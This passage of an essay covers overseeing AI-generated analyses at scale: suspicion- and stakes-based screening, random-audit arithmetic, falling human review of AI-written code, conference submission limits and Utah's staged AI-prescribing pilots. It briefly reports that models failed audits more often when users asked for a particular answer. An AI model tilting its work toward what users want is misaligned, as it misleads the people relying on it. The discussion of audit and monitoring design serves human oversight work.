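Choosing which analyses to check by how suspicious they look can still help. If screening directs checkers to the half of the analyses that contains 80% of the errors, 199 errors go undetected in the example above instead of 237. For AI-generated analysis, the prompt might be a better warning sign than the report, since models failed audits much more often when the user had asked for a particular answer.

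The other way to choose which analyses to check is by how much harm an error would do. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 analyses will change how doctors treat patients and the other 900 are exploratory. Suppose also that an error in one of the 100 does 20 times as much harm as an error in an exploratory analysis. If errors are equally common in both groups, the 100 account for 2,000 of the 2,900 units of expected harm. Checking only those 100 takes a tenth of the effort of checking everything and brings 69% of the benefit.

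An exploratory analysis can become important later, when somebody quotes it in a grant application or a treatment guideline. The organisation should label unchecked results as unchecked and require a check before anyone acts on them.

### Random audits

An organisation can audit a random sample of analyses to estimate how many errors remain in those it didn't select for suspicion or high stakes. Checking only the selected analyses doesn't provide that estimate. Reviewers can examine the sample much more thoroughly than they could examine every analysis.

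If the auditors find no serious errors in 300 analyses, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, each analysis would have a 0.99 chance of being sound, and the chance of drawing 300 sound ones in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The higher the error rate, the less likely an audit is to find no errors. If an audit of n analyses finds none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 analyses, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. A single error among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

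The calculation assumes that auditors find every error. If they find only 60%, a clean audit of 300 analyses puts the true error rate below about 1.7%. Some of the analyses they receive should therefore contain planted errors, to measure what share they catch.

An audit that finds no errors also tells reviewers only about the kinds of analysis it sampled. Checking 300 tables of averages and finding them sound, for example, doesn't show that the agent's survival analyses are sound. It is better to draw a separate sample from each important type of analysis, and another from the analyses an AI checker has passed.

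Where errors are common, a small audit is enough to begin with. If 15 of 50 analyses turn out to be wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 17% and 43%. That range is wide, but even 17% is too high for the agent's work to be used without checks.

Audits measure errors but remove very few of them. With the starting values above, checking a random tenth of the analyses would still miss 287 of the 300 errors. The organisation can use the audit results to see whether its other checks are working and to estimate p instead of guessing it.

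### When output grows faster than review

Software companies have already faced this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. A pull request, like a journal manuscript, normally goes to a reviewer before it is accepted.

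By April 2026, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests with no human review grew faster than the percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By the end of the period, those 100 had become about 310, and 99 of them had none. Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total than before, but they also approved many more without commenting.

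The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the changes with such traces. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for the others. Some of this fall may reflect longer changes rather than less attention, and the second group includes any AI-written code that left no trace.

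At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems fair.

An unchanged reversal rate is weak evidence that the code is as good as before. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking closely. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and developers notice and reverse half of them, so the reversal rate is 2.5%. If the faulty share doubles to 10% and developers notice only a quarter, the rate is still 2.5%. He et al. also point out that the reversal rate does not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

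The equivalent measure for data analysis, the number of corrections or complaints, would be even less informative. Faulty software sometimes crashes, but an analysis that counted legs instead of patients still produces an ordinary-looking p-value. A manager who sees few complaints should ask how many analyses anyone checked closely enough to find a fault. A random audit avoids this problem because auditors check the analyses they select whether or not anyone has noticed a fault.

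Organisations should also record what reviewers did, not just whether they approved. Coverage, as the model defines it, was 68% at this company if any approval counts and 21% if only reviews with a comment count. Some silent approvals must have followed careful reading, so the true figure is probably between the two.

### Limiting what comes in

Some conferences have tried to reduce the number of papers they must check. STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

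For 2027, STOC limited each author to five submissions and made the papers public under the authors' names. Reviewers can therefore give a paper to an AI system without breaking confidentiality. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and STOC's public list contains 1,665.

There might have been more submissions without the limit, but a limit per author does little when most of the growth comes from additional authors. ICLR instead restricted submissions from groups of authors who supply no reviewer. The year before, it had rejected a quarter of such papers without full review, but it had also accepted many excellent ones, so it chose to limit their number instead of banning them.

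STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching every video would take about 700 hours, so the requirement saves effort mainly by discouraging authors who can't explain their results from submitting.

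Anyone who commissions an AI-generated analysis could reasonably be required to explain, without the agent's help, why the analysis used its comparison group and what would have changed the conclusion. A good explanation would show that they understand the work without proving it right, but if they can't give one, a specialist's hour is better spent on something else.

Limiting how many analyses a researcher may submit for checking creates a risk that doesn't arise with mathematical proofs. A researcher who may submit five analyses can run 100 and submit the five with the smallest p-values. The limit would then reward the search for significance that the check is supposed to catch. Anyone who sets such a limit should also require the logs of the analyses that the researcher held back.

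### Checking less as evidence accumulates

Utah has written a gradual reduction in checking into its trials of AI prescribing. In one of them, an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne, a service that starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

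- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In a second stage covering 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample each week, until the pilot ends in October 2027.

An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

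Prescribing an acne cream is a much narrower task than analysing a dataset, but the same audit arithmetic applies to both. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 acne prescriptions, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. The renewal pilot's 250 error-free cases would put the rate below about 1.2%. Counting cases separately for each class of drug prevents a good record with one class from hiding a bad record with another.

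Once physicians review only a 10% sample of renewals, an average of nine wrong ones will go unreviewed before a physician sees one. That may be tolerable for an acne cream but not for a drug where one wrong dose can kill.

Critics object to the reduction itself. The American consumer group Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board urged Utah to suspend the renewal pilot.

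For AI-generated analysis, a staged plan is better than the unplanned decline at the software company, because somebody decides in advance what will go unchecked. But completing a set number of cases is a poor reason to move to the next stage if checkers found serious errors in them. The organisation should set the highest error rate it will accept, work out how many clean analyses would rule out a higher rate, and return to full checking if a later sample contains a serious error. It should also start again whenever the model, its instructions or the type of data changes, because the system may then make different mistakes, even if its previous 300 analyses were sound.
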